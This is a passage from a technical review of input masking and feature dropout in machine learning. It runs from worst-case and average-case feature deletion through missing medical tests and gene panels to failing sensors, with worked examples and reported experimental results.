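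Dekel and Shamir's *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (2008) gave the adversary a budget instead of a fixed number of deletions. Each feature has a value, such as how informative it is or how much a medical test costs, and the adversary can delete any set of features whose total value is within the budget. Their method also limits the largest weight, whereas FDROP penalises the sum of squared weights. This limit pushes the classifier to spread its weight over many features and makes training a linear program.

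In the longer journal version, *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (2009), Dekel, Shamir and Xiao generated 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and added two features that were exact copies of the label. When they deleted both copies at test time, a support vector machine got 47.7% of examples wrong, barely better than guessing. Their classifier, trained with a budget large enough to delete both copies, got 22% wrong, close to the error of about 20% that the flipped labels make unavoidable.

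Dekel and colleagues also tested their method on real data against a simulated adversary. It beat both a support vector machine and a faster version of Globerson and Roweis's method at telling handwritten digits apart, and it tied with the latter on breast cancer and spam data. But when every MNIST pixel counted equally towards the adversary's deletion limit, even a small limit let the adversary ruin all the classifiers. They avoided this by making informative pixels count for more. A worst-case adversary can easily be too strong to guide training usefully, and someone has to decide how much to restrain it.

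### Averaging over random deletion

Van der Maaten and colleagues thought the worst case too rare to train for, and preferred to minimise the average loss under random deletion. They gave the example of a search engine that drops a feature whenever computing it takes too long. Its operator can measure how often this happens to each feature and mask it at the same rate. This partly answers Globerson and Roweis's objection, because the operator no longer has to guess the deletion rates. But the masks are still independent of the data, whereas timeouts may well be more likely for long documents.

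Their method, marginalised corrupted features, needs a formula for the average loss, because 784 pixels allow $2^{784}$ masks, far too many to add up one by one. For squared error, that formula is the penalty derived earlier for linear models. For the exponential loss, $\exp(-\sum_j c_j)$, the calculation is also short. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the average of a product of independent terms is the product of their averages. With mask rate $\delta$ and rescaling, the average loss on one example is

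$$\prod_j \Big[\delta+(1-\delta)\,e^{-c_j/(1-\delta)}\Big].$$

Each factor covers both outcomes for one feature, kept or deleted, so the product of 784 factors accounts for every mask. Logistic loss has no such formula, so van der Maaten and colleagues minimised an upper bound, $\log(1+P)$, where $P$ is the product above.

The exact average also gave better results than sampling. On Amazon book reviews, using squared error, the test error fell as the number of randomly masked copies of each training review increased, and was lowest with the exact average, which is equivalent to infinitely many copies.

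One experiment tested protection against missing features by training on all 60,000 MNIST training images and setting a random share of the pixels in the test images to zero. For each share, the training mask rate was chosen using separate images with the same share missing. When half the pixels were missing, the masking method improved on ordinary training by 40% with squared loss, 47% with exponential loss and 60% with logistic loss. These figures are presumably relative reductions in error.

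They ran FDROP on the same task. Their logistic version had a lower error than FDROP at every level of deletion, but the squared and exponential versions beat FDROP only when many pixels were missing. FDROP improved only modestly on an ordinary classifier with hinge loss. The choice of loss doesn't explain the logistic version's advantage, because without any protection against deletion, hinge loss did better than logistic, squared or exponential loss.

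Van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that it is better to prepare for the average case than for the worst. Their result is convincing for random deletion, but hardly surprising, since they trained for exactly the kind of deletion they tested. They did not test what happens when an adversary chooses which pixels to delete. A spam filter may face something closer to that, so the experiment supports random masking more for faulty sensors than for spam.

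### When random deletion is the worst case

Blanchet and colleagues connected the two approaches by changing what the adversary can do. In their game, a statistician chooses the weights of a model and an opponent chooses how to distort the features. The opponent multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a random number $\xi_j$, under these rules:

$$0\le \xi_j\le \frac{1}{1-\delta},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi_j]=1,\qquad \xi_1,\ldots,\xi_d \text{ independent of each other and of } (x,y).$$

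At $\delta=0.5$, the multipliers must lie between 0 and 2 and average 1. The opponent could leave a feature alone, draw its multiplier uniformly from that range, or flip a coin between 0.5 and 1.5. It could also flip a coin between 0 and 2, which is masking with rescaling at a rate of 0.5. By the theorem, masking gives the highest expected loss of any permitted distortion, whatever weights the statistician chooses. The statistician's best defence is therefore to minimise the average loss under masking.

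The proof relies on the loss being convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Hold every multiplier except $\xi_j$ fixed, and let $f(\xi_j)$ be the loss. With $b=1/(1-\delta)$ as the largest permitted multiplier, convexity gives

$$f(\xi_j)\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac{\xi_j}{b}\Big)f(0)+\frac{\xi_j}{b}\,f(b).$$

Because $\xi_j$ averages 1, averaging both sides turns the right-hand side into $\delta f(0)+(1-\delta)f(b)$, which is the expected loss when masking hides the feature with probability $\delta$. So no permitted distortion of that feature gives a higher expected loss than masking it. Repeating the argument one feature at a time proves the result for all of them.

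The same holds for squared error, where only the mean and variance of the multipliers matter. At $\delta=0.5$, the variance is 0.25 for the coin flip between 0.5 and 1.5, 1/3 for the even draw, and 1 for masking, which is the largest possible.

The theorem guarantees that if the features in the training data are distorted in any way the rules permit, the trained model's expected loss will be no higher than the average masked loss that training minimised. In the earlier example with a strong feature A and a weak feature B, masking at 0.5 gives weights of 1/3 and 1/6 and an average masked loss of 0.50, so no permitted distortion can raise that model's squared error above 0.50. For the model trained without masking, the worst permitted distortion gives an error of 0.78.

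The result holds for generalised linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression. If the opponent can link the noise in different features, Blanchet and colleagues show that the worst case is masking that hides whole blocks of features together. Neural networks are harder to analyse because their loss is generally not convex in the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, Blanchet and colleagues found no general result about input noise, only a rough argument that masking is close to the worst case when the noise is small.

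### A mask rate that shrinks with the data

So far the guarantee covers distorted copies of the training examples, and says nothing about new examples from the same source. Blanchet and colleagues extended it by setting the mask rate to

$$\delta=\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad c=\frac{z\,\sigma}{\mu},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The number $z$ sets the desired confidence and is 1.28 for 90%. The other two quantities have to be estimated from the data: $\sigma$ is how much the loss varies from one example to another, and $\mu$ is how quickly the average loss rises as masking begins.

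In large samples, the ordinary training loss is lower than the true loss, meaning the loss on new data, about half the time. Masking raises the training loss, and the formula raises it just enough to exceed the true loss with a chosen probability. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10 features, Blanchet and colleagues aimed for probabilities of 80%, 90% and 95%, and the masked loss exceeded the true loss in 77%, 88% and 94% of runs. When they picked the mask rate by cross-validation, which compares rates on held-out parts of the training data, the masked loss exceeded the true loss in only 52% of runs.

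In another simulation, with 50 examples, 100 features and very noisy targets, the formula gave a mask rate of about 26% for 90% confidence. That is close to the 20% that Srivastava and colleagues favoured for neural networks. With 5,000 examples of the same problem, the formula would give 2.6%.

Shrinking the mask rate as the dataset grows makes sense if the goal is to avoid being misled by a small sample. It makes less sense if the goal is tolerance of missing data or invariance, the two benefits people usually want from input masking. Collecting more data doesn't make a sensor less likely to fail, and more photographs from the same two countries don't make grass a more reliable sign of cows in a third. At a mask rate of 0.026, a linear model is nearly the same as one trained without masking.

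### Changes that the guarantees do not cover

"Worst case" means different things in FDROP and in Blanchet and colleagues' theorem. FDROP's adversary sees each example and its correct answer before choosing what to delete. The theorem's adversary can know the weights, but its noise must be independent of the data, so it cannot imitate a spammer who removes the most telling word from each spam email.

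The rule that multipliers average 1 excludes another common problem, a feature that is always missing, because its multiplier is always 0. If feature A disappears permanently in the two-feature example, the masked model's squared error is 0.72, well above the guaranteed 0.50. The guarantee does cover features that go missing independently with probability at most $\delta$, provided the remaining values are rescaled.

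The table lists which changes each method's training loss accounts for.

| Change at test time | FDROP | Random masking in a generalised linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Features vanish independently at random | Yes, if at most $K$ vanish per example | Yes, up to rate $\delta$, with rescaling |
| One pixel is permanently dead | Yes | No |
| A spammer removes the most telling word | Yes | No |
| A shortcut reverses | No | No |

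The last row is the one that matters for invariance. Reversing a shortcut amounts to multiplying it by −1, which the rules forbid. In the two-feature example, the masked model's error is 1.42 if A reverses and 0.75 if B reverses.

Allowing negative multipliers would not be enough to fix this, because the other two rules also protect the shortcut. When the noise averages 1 and is independent of the data, the average product of a feature and the target cannot change:

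$$\mathbb{E}[\xi_j x_j y]=\mathbb{E}[\xi_j]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j y]=\mathbb{E}[x_j y].$$

In the cow and camel example, grass and cows each score +1, and sand and camels each score −1. The product of the background and animal scores averages 0.7 across the two training countries and −0.4 in the third. In every distorted dataset that the guarantee covers, the average is still 0.7. The guarantee therefore covers only datasets where the shortcut still works on average, which it doesn't in the third country.

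FDROP's adversary is stronger, but it can only remove support for the right answer, not turn it into support for the wrong one. In the email with contributions of 1.2, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, deleting the first word leaves a total of 0.6, so the classifier is still right. But if legitimate senders start using that word and spammers stop, its weight supports the wrong answer. A legitimate email that would otherwise have a total of 0.6 in its favour drops to −0.6 if it contains the word, and the filter blocks it.

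Van der Maaten and colleagues suggested that their success with missing pixels might extend to domain shift, where the test data come from a different source. They proposed, as future work, choosing the noise so that the training data resemble the new data, which requires some knowledge of the new source.

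## Missing tests and genes: one network for every pattern of gaps

Hospitals rarely measure the same things for every patient. One hospital may order a blood test that another skips, and one laboratory may look for mutations in 197 genes while another covers 22. Training a separate model for each combination of available measurements is impossible, because 197 genes allow about $2\times10^{59}$ combinations. Masking lets a single network handle them all. With enough flexibility and data, the network learns the best prediction for every pattern of gaps in its training masks. But on complete records, that ideal network depends on shortcuts just as much as it would without masking. Experiments on patient data show clear benefits when tests are missing at random. The evidence is weaker for real gaps, which often carry information about the patient.

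### One term in the loss for each pattern

Suppose the network receives the masked features together with a mask indicator, and the program draws each mask $m$ without looking at the patient's data. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. Writing $f$ for that probability, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(y\mid m\odot x,\,m)\big]=\sum_m p(m)\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\log f(y\mid m\odot x,\,m)\big].$$

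Each term on the right corresponds to one mask, weighted by how often the program draws it. The mask indicator identifies the mask in the network's input, so a flexible enough network can minimise every term separately, as if it were a different model for each pattern.

Take the mask that leaves only age and blood pressure visible. Suppose that 30% of patients with a particular age and blood pressure return to hospital. If the network predicts 30% for all of them, its average loss is 0.61. Predicting 10% gives 0.76, and predicting 50% gives 0.69. No prediction beats the true rate, so the best network satisfies

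$$f^*(y\mid m\odot x,\,m)=p(y\mid x_{\text{obs}}),$$

where $x_{\text{obs}}$ is the set of visible features and their values. Covert and colleagues derive this result and point out that under squared error the same argument gives the average target among patients who share those visible values.

The argument holds only if the masks are independent of the data, because otherwise the terms could average over different populations. If doctors' decisions had created the gaps, the term for a missing glucose test would cover only patients whose doctors saw no need for the test, and these patients may be healthier than the rest.

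### Why complete records keep their shortcuts

The mask that hides nothing contributes the ordinary training loss on complete data, so the best prediction for that term is still $p(y\mid x)$. A higher mask rate gives this term less weight but doesn't move its minimum. If grass helps to predict cows in the training photographs, an ideal network trained with masking uses the grass in a complete photograph as fully as an ideal network trained without masking.

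The earlier example with a strong feature A and a weak feature B makes the contrast with linear models visible. If the target and the noise are normally distributed, the ideal network's squared errors are easy to work out:

| Situation at test time | Linear, no masking | Linear, masking at 0.5, rescaled | Ideal network, masking with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features as in training | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
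| A missing | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B missing | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| A reverses sign | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| B reverses sign | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Unlike the linear model, the ideal network can change its weights depending on which features are missing. It therefore gets the lowest possible error when a feature is missing, and behaves exactly like the unmasked model when a feature reverses.

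If masking does move a real network toward stable features, the cause must be something this ideal leaves out. A small network may lack the capacity to store a good rule for every pattern and have to compromise, as the linear model does. Even a large network uses mostly the same weights for all patterns, and a few hundred patients are too few to learn a separate rule for each. Shared weights also determine what the network does with inputs unlike any in training, such as a cow on a beach, which the formula does not cover.

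Filling masked entries with a value that also occurs in the data can distort predictions. Suppose half of patients carry a mutation, and 80% of carriers and 40% of non-carriers die within a year. A program records the mutation as 1 or 0, masks it half the time with a 0, and supplies no indicator. Two thirds of the zeros the network sees are then masked values, with a death rate of 60%, and one third are real non-carriers, with a rate of 40%. The network's best prediction for every zero is therefore 53%, which is too low for a patient whose test is missing and too high for a confirmed non-carrier. The predicted difference between carriers and non-carriers shrinks from 40 percentage points to 27. This reduces reliance on the mutation whether it is a shortcut or a stable cause of the disease.

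### Knockout: choosing a value that no patient has

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, avoid this ambiguity without adding an indicator. They fill hidden features with a placeholder that real data never contain, so the network can recognise a gap from the value itself. Their recommendations depend on the kind of feature:

| Kind of feature | Preparation | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
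| Category with $N$ possible values | Number them 1 to $N$ | $N+1$ |
| Number with a fixed range, such as a test score | Scale to between 0 and 1 | −1 |
| Number with a limit on one side | Scale so that the limit is 0 | −1 |
| Number with no limits | Shift and scale to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 10 or −10 |
| Image | Scale to between 0 and 1 | All zeros, or the average image |
| Long list of numbers computed by another network | Shift and scale to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | All zeros |

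In the last two rows, an input of all zeros is still easy to recognise, even though zero is an ordinary value for a single pixel or number. A list of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers almost never comes close to all zeros, and its distance from that point is typically about 32. An image filled with −1 would be even easier to recognise, but Nguyen and colleagues found that such extreme inputs could make training unstable. When they trained networks to outline brain tumours on scans, the average image worked better as a placeholder than a constant image of 0 or −1.

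The simulations agree closely with the theory. In a classification task with two continuous inputs, ordinary training gave an error rate of 0.03% on complete data and Knockout gave 0.07%. When only the first input was available, the ordinary network, given the average in place of the second, had an error rate of 39.7%. Knockout's was 25.6%, close to the 25.3% from a direct estimate of the best possible prediction from that input. Masked training with the average as the placeholder gave 35.5%. It also raised the error on complete data to 2.1%, because the average could be either a placeholder or a real value.

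Nguyen and colleagues used medical records to predict which of 789 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within five years. They tested with one feature removed at a time. Knockout did better than filling gaps with averages for the vast majority of features, and mostly better than masking with an average as the placeholder.

They also adapted the masks to features that disappear together. Their street-tree dataset contains a street photograph and an aerial photograph of each tree, and a fixed network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. In practice, a missing photograph removes its whole list, so hiding individual numbers during training does not match the gaps the classifier will face. With only the street photograph available in Columbus, hiding whole lists gave an F1 score of 0.417, compared with 0.381 for hiding individual numbers and 0.357 for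 no masking. (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are right.) With only the aerial photograph, hiding whole lists did not help, scoring 0.309 compared with 0.313 for no masking.

Prostate cancer detection from three kinds of MRI scan gave a similarly mixed result. With only the T2-weighted scan, Knockout raised F1 from 0.432 to 0.639, but with only the ADC scan it lowered F1 from 0.687 to 0.601. The AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it) rose only from 0.687 to 0.694 with the T2-weighted scan alone, so masking seems to have improved the cut-off between positive and negative predictions much more than the ranking of patients. With all three scans available, the AUC was 0.774 with or without masking.

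Knockout can also help when some information is available only during training. Nguyen and colleagues trained an image classifier on deliberately unreliable labels, along with who supplied each label and how long that person took. When they hid these extra details half the time during training, the classifier was 57.4% accurate on new images without these details, compared with 55.2% for a network trained with the details always visible and 51.1% for one trained without them.

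Nguyen and colleagues did not compare Knockout with the obvious alternative, training a separate model for each expected pattern of gaps, because of the computation required. But many hospitals face only a few patterns and could train a model for each. The researchers also caution that their theory assumes a very flexible network and plenty of data, and they leave changes of environment to future work.

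### SHIFT: gene panels that differ between hospitals

*SHIFT* applies the same idea to cancer survival with far less data. It turns each gene into a separate unit of a transformer network and excludes missing genes from the attention step, so the mask indicator works as a switch. The varying number of hidden genes described earlier comes from a method called variable-rate masking. For patient $i$, the number is

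$$k_i \sim \text{Uniform}\{0,1,\ldots,\lfloor f d\rfloor\},$$

where $d$ is the number of genes and $f$ is the largest fraction it may hide. Covert and colleagues had used the same scheme with $f=1$.

Varying the masking rate gives complete records more weight in training. Hiding each of 36 genes independently with probability 0.25 would leave a record complete about once in 31,000 draws, so the complete-data term would have almost no weight in the loss. Variable-rate masking with $f=0.5$ leaves one record in 19 complete.

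The training data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection. For glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the training set had 420 patients with 36 genomic measurements each. The test cohorts were 93 patients from another American programme, CPTAC, and 138 from Germany, all with the same 36 measurements. For squamous cell lung cancer, the training set had 470 patients and 197 genes. The test cohorts were 101 CPTAC patients with data for all 197 genes and 102 patients from a US centre with data for only 22 of those genes.

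The score was the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order of risk, so 0.5 is guessing. The developers trained five models on different splits of the training data and averaged their risk scores. The results for each value of $f$ were as follows, where "validation" means held-out TCGA patients, scored separately for each of the five models and then averaged:

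| $f$ | Glioblastoma, validation | Glioblastoma, CPTAC | Glioblastoma, Germany | Lung, validation | Lung, CPTAC | Lung, US (22 genes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no masking) | 0.549 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.488 | 0.597 | 0.555 |
| 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.602 | 0.570 |
| 0.75 | 0.521 | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.542 |
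| 1 | 0.530 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.536 |

The developers chose 0.5 because it performed most consistently across the cohorts. At that setting, masking improved the score in all four external cohorts. But the choice was based partly on those cohorts, so their scores are not an independent test of it. Validation on TCGA patients alone would have favoured 0.25 for both cancers, though only slightly for lung cancer. At 0.25, masking still raises the score by 0.060 in the German cohort and 0.018 in the glioblastoma CPTAC cohort, but it barely changes the score in the US cohort and lowers it by 0.024 in the lung CPTAC cohort.

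The glioblastoma columns are direct evidence about invariance, since no measurements were missing and the patients came from new hospitals. Masking at 0.5 lowered the score on TCGA patients and raised it elsewhere, as expected if masking had reduced the network's reliance on features peculiar to TCGA. Under the per-pattern argument, this cannot happen to an ideal network, but a network trained on 420 patients is far from ideal. Less overfitting would explain the gain in new hospitals more simply, though it fits less well with the lower validation score.

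All these scores are close to chance, and the cohorts are small. *MIST*, a later model from an overlapping team, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.488 to 0.680 for its score on 132 German glioblastoma patients. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than that interval suggests, but *SHIFT* does not thoroughly test whether the differences are significant.

The US lung cohort lacks 175 of the 197 genes, but masking at 0.5 never hides more than 98 during training, so the network has to extrapolate. Only $f=1$ would have hidden 175 or more genes, in about 12% of draws, and it scored lower than no masking at all. Masking at 0.5 was the best setting for this cohort, but not because the network had trained on gaps this large.

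Cox regression, a simpler method and the standard statistical model for survival, also scored 0.570 on the 22 genes when the missing genes were set to their average values in the training data. Filling them in from the five most similar training patients cut its score to about 0.50. Among the models trained on only the 22 shared genes, a network designed for tables of genomic data did best, with 0.528. With unlimited data, a model trained for exactly those genes would score at least as high on them as one trained on all 197. Its lower score here suggests that the extra genes improved the shared weights, though the difference could also be chance.

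A network that accepts missing inputs can also train on patients with incomplete data. Adding the 102 US patients to the training data raised the lung CPTAC score from 0.602 to 0.629. But when the developers averaged only the three models with the best validation scores, adding these patients made no difference.

### Adding tissue slides

*MIST*, which hides tissue slides as well as individual genes, uses almost the same genomic network as *SHIFT*. The table gives the average C-index of five models on two cohorts from outside the training data, with each kind of masking removed in turn.

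| Training | Kidney cancer, CPTAC | Lung cancer, US |
|---|---|---|
| Genes and slides masked | 0.646 | 0.571 |
| Only slides masked | 0.642 | 0.577 |
| Only genes masked | 0.610 | 0.569 |

Masking genes made almost no difference, even in the lung cohort with 175 missing genes. Hiding slides may have helped with kidney cancer, but the five models trained without it varied widely (standard deviation 0.07). Every test patient in both cohorts had a slide, so neither result shows what happens when slides are missing.

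The genes may have carried little predictive information for masking to preserve. A version of the model that used only genes, trained with the same masking, scored between 0.489 and 0.510 on the four main external cohorts. It scored 0.489 in the US lung cohort, whereas the very similar network in *SHIFT* averaged 0.537 across its five models. That difference of about 0.05 on the same patients is reason for some suspicion about the smaller gains credited to masking.

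### Gaps that carry information

The main objection to random masking in medicine is that real tests go missing for reasons. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so a missing answer is itself a warning sign.

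They distinguish two quantities that a model could aim for:

$$p(y\mid x_{\text{obs}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y\mid x_{\text{obs}},\,m).$$

The left-hand one uses only the recorded values, while the right-hand one also uses which values are missing. A network trained on randomly masked complete records learns the left-hand one, because the gaps in its training data carry no information.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a brain injury, and 80 of them cannot answer, compared with 180 of the other 900. The risk among patients with a missing answer is then 80 in 260, or 31%. A network trained with random masks on complete records would predict 10%, the rate among all patients. Among patients who do answer, the average risk is 20 in 740, or about 3%, but the network would put it at 10% too.

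Fitting a separate model to the patients with each pattern of gaps captures this information. Catoire and colleagues cite earlier proofs that this approach gives the best predictions in large samples, whatever the reason for the gaps. A masked network can also learn this information if its training records contain natural gaps and it can distinguish them from artificial ones. In their Alzheimer's experiment, Nguyen and colleagues made the two distinguishable by filling artificial gaps with 10 and natural gaps with −10. *SHIFT* and *MIST* mark both kinds of gap the same way, so their networks can learn only a blend of the two quantities.

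Using gaps as information is risky because the reasons for them can change. If ambulance crews start bringing medication lists, a missing answer no longer points to a brain injury, and the 31% becomes a false alarm. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* warns that publishing a model can cause such a change. A score chart that lists cholesterol may well prompt doctors to measure it more often. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of clinical prediction methods, cautions that models with missing-value indicators may transfer poorly to places with different testing protocols.

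A network can therefore use the pattern of gaps as a shortcut. Randomly masking complete records prevents it from learning this shortcut, which is a narrow form of invariance. But the network then loses useful information wherever gaps still occur for the same reasons as before. The benefit is less certain when the training records already have informative gaps, because the data may then be insufficient to recover $p(y\mid x_{\text{obs}})$, as Catoire and colleagues show.

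### Two hospitals with opposite testing habits

A study of COVID-19 patients at two Dutch hospitals shows how completely testing habits can differ. Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning with robustness to missing data*, predicted the result of a patient's coronavirus test from up to 27 laboratory tests and a chest X-ray score. They trained on 640 patients from Bernhoven Hospital and tested on 488 from Jeroen Bosch Hospital. About 60% of patients had COVID-19 at each. Their counts give the following shares of patients who received two of the blood tests:

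| Blood test and hospital | Share tested, with COVID-19 | Share tested, without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| D-dimer, Bernhoven (training) | 3% | 20% |
| D-dimer, Jeroen Bosch (test) | 73% | 46% |
| Procalcitonin, Bernhoven (training) | 45% | 86% |
| Procalcitonin, Jeroen Bosch (test) | 91% | 60% |

At Bernhoven, a missing procalcitonin result was four times as common among patients with COVID-19 as among the others, but at Jeroen Bosch it was far more common among patients without COVID-19. A network that learned in training to predict COVID-19 from whether the result was missing would get the relationship backwards in the test.

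Çallı and colleagues set masked inputs to zero, and the best mask rate for their main network was 0.6. Natural gaps would look the same as masked ones under this scheme, so masking would weaken the misleading clue that a missing result gives. At a rate of 0.6, procalcitonin would appear missing for 82% of Bernhoven patients with COVID-19 and 66% of those without, which lowers the ratio from 4 to about 1.25. But masking doesn't weaken the clue given by a visible result, because it hides the same fraction of results in both groups. A visible result remains about twice as common among patients without COVID-19. The study did not measure how much either effect contributed to its results.

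Masking improved the models' predictions when inputs were missing at random. On Bernhoven patients with many inputs deleted, it raised the AUC of an ordinary network from 0.799 to 0.838 and that of a random forest from 0.796 to 0.831. The main network, which also had to reconstruct the masked values during training, reached 0.843. When trained without masking, the main network has nothing to reconstruct and should be practically the same as the ordinary one, yet it scored 0.763 compared with the ordinary network's 0.799. That gap of 0.036 gives a rough idea of how much training runs can differ.

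On the 250 Jeroen Bosch patients with all 28 inputs, the masked network significantly outperformed every neural network trained without masking. Like the gain on the German glioblastoma patients, this one was on complete records from a new hospital. It could again come from less overfitting, since the training set was small and the study did not compare the models on complete records from Bernhoven. A random forest trained without masking did about as well as the masked network.

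The masked network also worked on smaller sets of tests without retraining. With six inputs that most hospitals in rich countries can obtain, it had an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.901 for the same network trained on only those six. With seven inexpensive inputs, the figures were 0.919 and 0.912.

### When the rate of missing data changes

Gaps can cause problems between sites even when they are completely random. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, found that one American healthcare provider had recorded only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, although the true share in the region was between about 76% and 90%. Many had been vaccinated elsewhere, and the records did not distinguish "not vaccinated" from "not recorded". Adding a question about vaccination to the intake form would change the data even if the patients stayed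 the same.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a mask indicator solves this problem in principle. If gaps are random, or depend only on features that are always recorded, the best prediction for a given set of visible values is the same at every rate of missing data. This is the per-pattern result applied to two sites instead of two masks. The sites differ in how often each pattern of gaps occurs, but the best predictor for each pattern is the same at both.

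Without an indicator of which features are missing, the best model for one site can be useless at another. In one of the paper's examples, two features carry identical information, but the first is nearly always missing at the training site and the second is nearly always missing at the new site. The best linear model for the training site puts nearly all its weight on the second feature, so at the new site it does no better than always predicting the average.

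In another example, the model uses one feature to cancel irrelevant variation in a second, as the clinic did when it subtracted the weight of a patient's clothes. If the first feature is missing and replaced with zero, the irrelevant variation stays in the prediction. With suitable numbers, the model then does worse than always predicting the average, with a squared error of 10 instead of 2. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derive a correction that needs only unlabelled records from the new site, because it depends on how often each feature is nonzero at the two sites.

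It is harder to prepare a model for a change in why values are missing than for a change in how many are missing. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) trained models on synthetic data with completely random gaps, then tested them on gaps that depended on other recorded values. Its method, StableMiss, came 39% closer to the best possible error than the next-best method. When the two kinds of gaps were swapped, the improvement was 24%. Methods that handle one kind of gap well can evidently differ a lot from each other when the kind changes.

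A designer who knows how the new hospital collects data can use that knowledge in training. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) recommends developing and testing a clinical model to match how it will handle missing data in use. In its simulations and one real example, many common combinations of methods that ignored this gave worse predictions or misleading accuracy estimates. For the US lung cancer panel, the natural choice would be to hide the same 175 genes in some training records, but *SHIFT* tested only random masks.

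When the new site is unknown, the designer has to guess which data will be missing there. *MIRRAMS* (2025) imitates an unseen hospital's gaps by adding random ones to training records that are already incomplete, and trains the model to perform well on both versions. The method makes no assumption about why data are missing. But the paper acknowledges that a badly chosen mask rate can make the added gaps unrealistic and harm performance.

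## Failing sensors: hiding channels to survive faults and noise

A flat battery or a broken cable usually stops a sensor working regardless of what it would have measured, so random masks resemble sensor faults more than gaps in medical records. Networks trained with some channels hidden lose much less accuracy when sensors fail. In one recent study, this training also protected a network against noise, but two simpler networks trained the same way failed badly in noise. Masking cannot help when the lost sensor was the only source of a piece of information.

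### DropIn: a committee inside one network

A recurrent network processes a sequence of sensor readings one step at a time and keeps an internal state that summarises the readings so far. *DropIn* (Bacciu, Crecchi and Morelli, 2017) applied input masking to an echo state network, a recurrent network whose input and internal connections keep their random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. It used one random mask per sequence, so a hidden sensor stayed hidden throughout, as a failed sensor would.

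They described the trained network as a committee. A network with $N$ inputs contains $2^N$ subnetworks, one for each set of visible inputs, and masking trains them all at once because they share weights. This is the same as the per-pattern training described in the previous section.

In the first task, the network used the signal strength at four fixed receivers to predict whether a person carrying a radio device through an office was about to change rooms. In the second, it used five presence sensors and a cleaning robot's position to predict whether the kitchen would stay free of people while the robot cleaned. The table gives the test results with every sensor working.

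| Mask rate | Room change, accuracy | Kitchen, average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 83.3% | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 77.8% | 0.181 |
| 0.7 | 57.1% | 0.147 |

Masking hurt performance in the room-change task. At a mask rate of 0.7, the network received no input from any receiver in 24% of its training passes. But when one receiver failed, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to about 60%, while the network masked at 0.2 reached about 90%, higher than its own score with all four working. Bacciu and colleagues attribute that rise to training with about one input missing on average. That can't be the full explanation, because at this rate the network trains on complete inputs exactly as often as on inputs with one receiver missing (41% of the time each). The test set contained only 42 walks, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

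In the kitchen task, masking appeared to help even when nothing was missing, but the evidence is weak because the ordinary network had the lowest validation error and the test set had only about 21 recordings. The results with missing sensors are clearer. Losing one input raised the ordinary network's error from 0.21 to 0.35 but barely changed the error of the network masked at 0.7.

Because masking worsened performance in the first task, Bacciu and colleagues suggest deploying two networks, an ordinary one for when every sensor works and one trained with masking to take over when a sensor fails.

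### Fresh masks and fixed copies

In a follow-up paper, *Augmenting Recurrent Neural Networks Resilience by Dropout*, Bacciu and Crecchi tested three kinds of recurrent network. They compared masking with data augmentation, in which they added masked copies of the training sequences to the dataset.

In the room-change task, accuracy fell about as steeply with augmentation as with ordinary training. In the kitchen task, both methods helped, and the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with many adjustable weights, did better with augmentation. In the third task, predicting deaths in intensive care from 31 inputs, augmentation had no effect, and masking clearly helped only the echo state network, once about six inputs were missing.

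Bacciu and Crecchi conclude that masking is not equivalent to augmentation, but their experiments show this only for augmentation with a limited number of masked copies. Both methods train on examples with missing inputs, though masking draws new ones on every pass. Van der Maaten and colleagues had found that test error keeps falling as the number of masked copies grows, so the number of different masks may explain much of the gap between them.

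### Lost channels and weak signals

A monitoring network can fail because sensors stop working or because noise drowns out the signal. Kurosawa (2026) tested these two problems separately in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*. The task was to decide whether a short recording contained an event. The 28,462 recordings came from Japanese earthquake sensors, an optical fibre that measures strain along its length in a Utah borehole, and vibration sensors on industrial machines. Kurosawa converted each recording to eight channels of 256 samples.

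During training, sensor dropout multiplied each channel $c$ by a random $m_c$:

$$\tilde{x}_{c,t}=m_c\,x_{c,t},\qquad P(m_c=0)=0.2,\qquad \sum_{c=1}^{8} m_c\ge 1.$$

The last condition keeps at least one channel visible. On average, 1.6 of the eight channels are hidden. All eight are visible in 17% of draws and exactly four in about 5%. Only one is visible in about 1 of every 12,000 draws.

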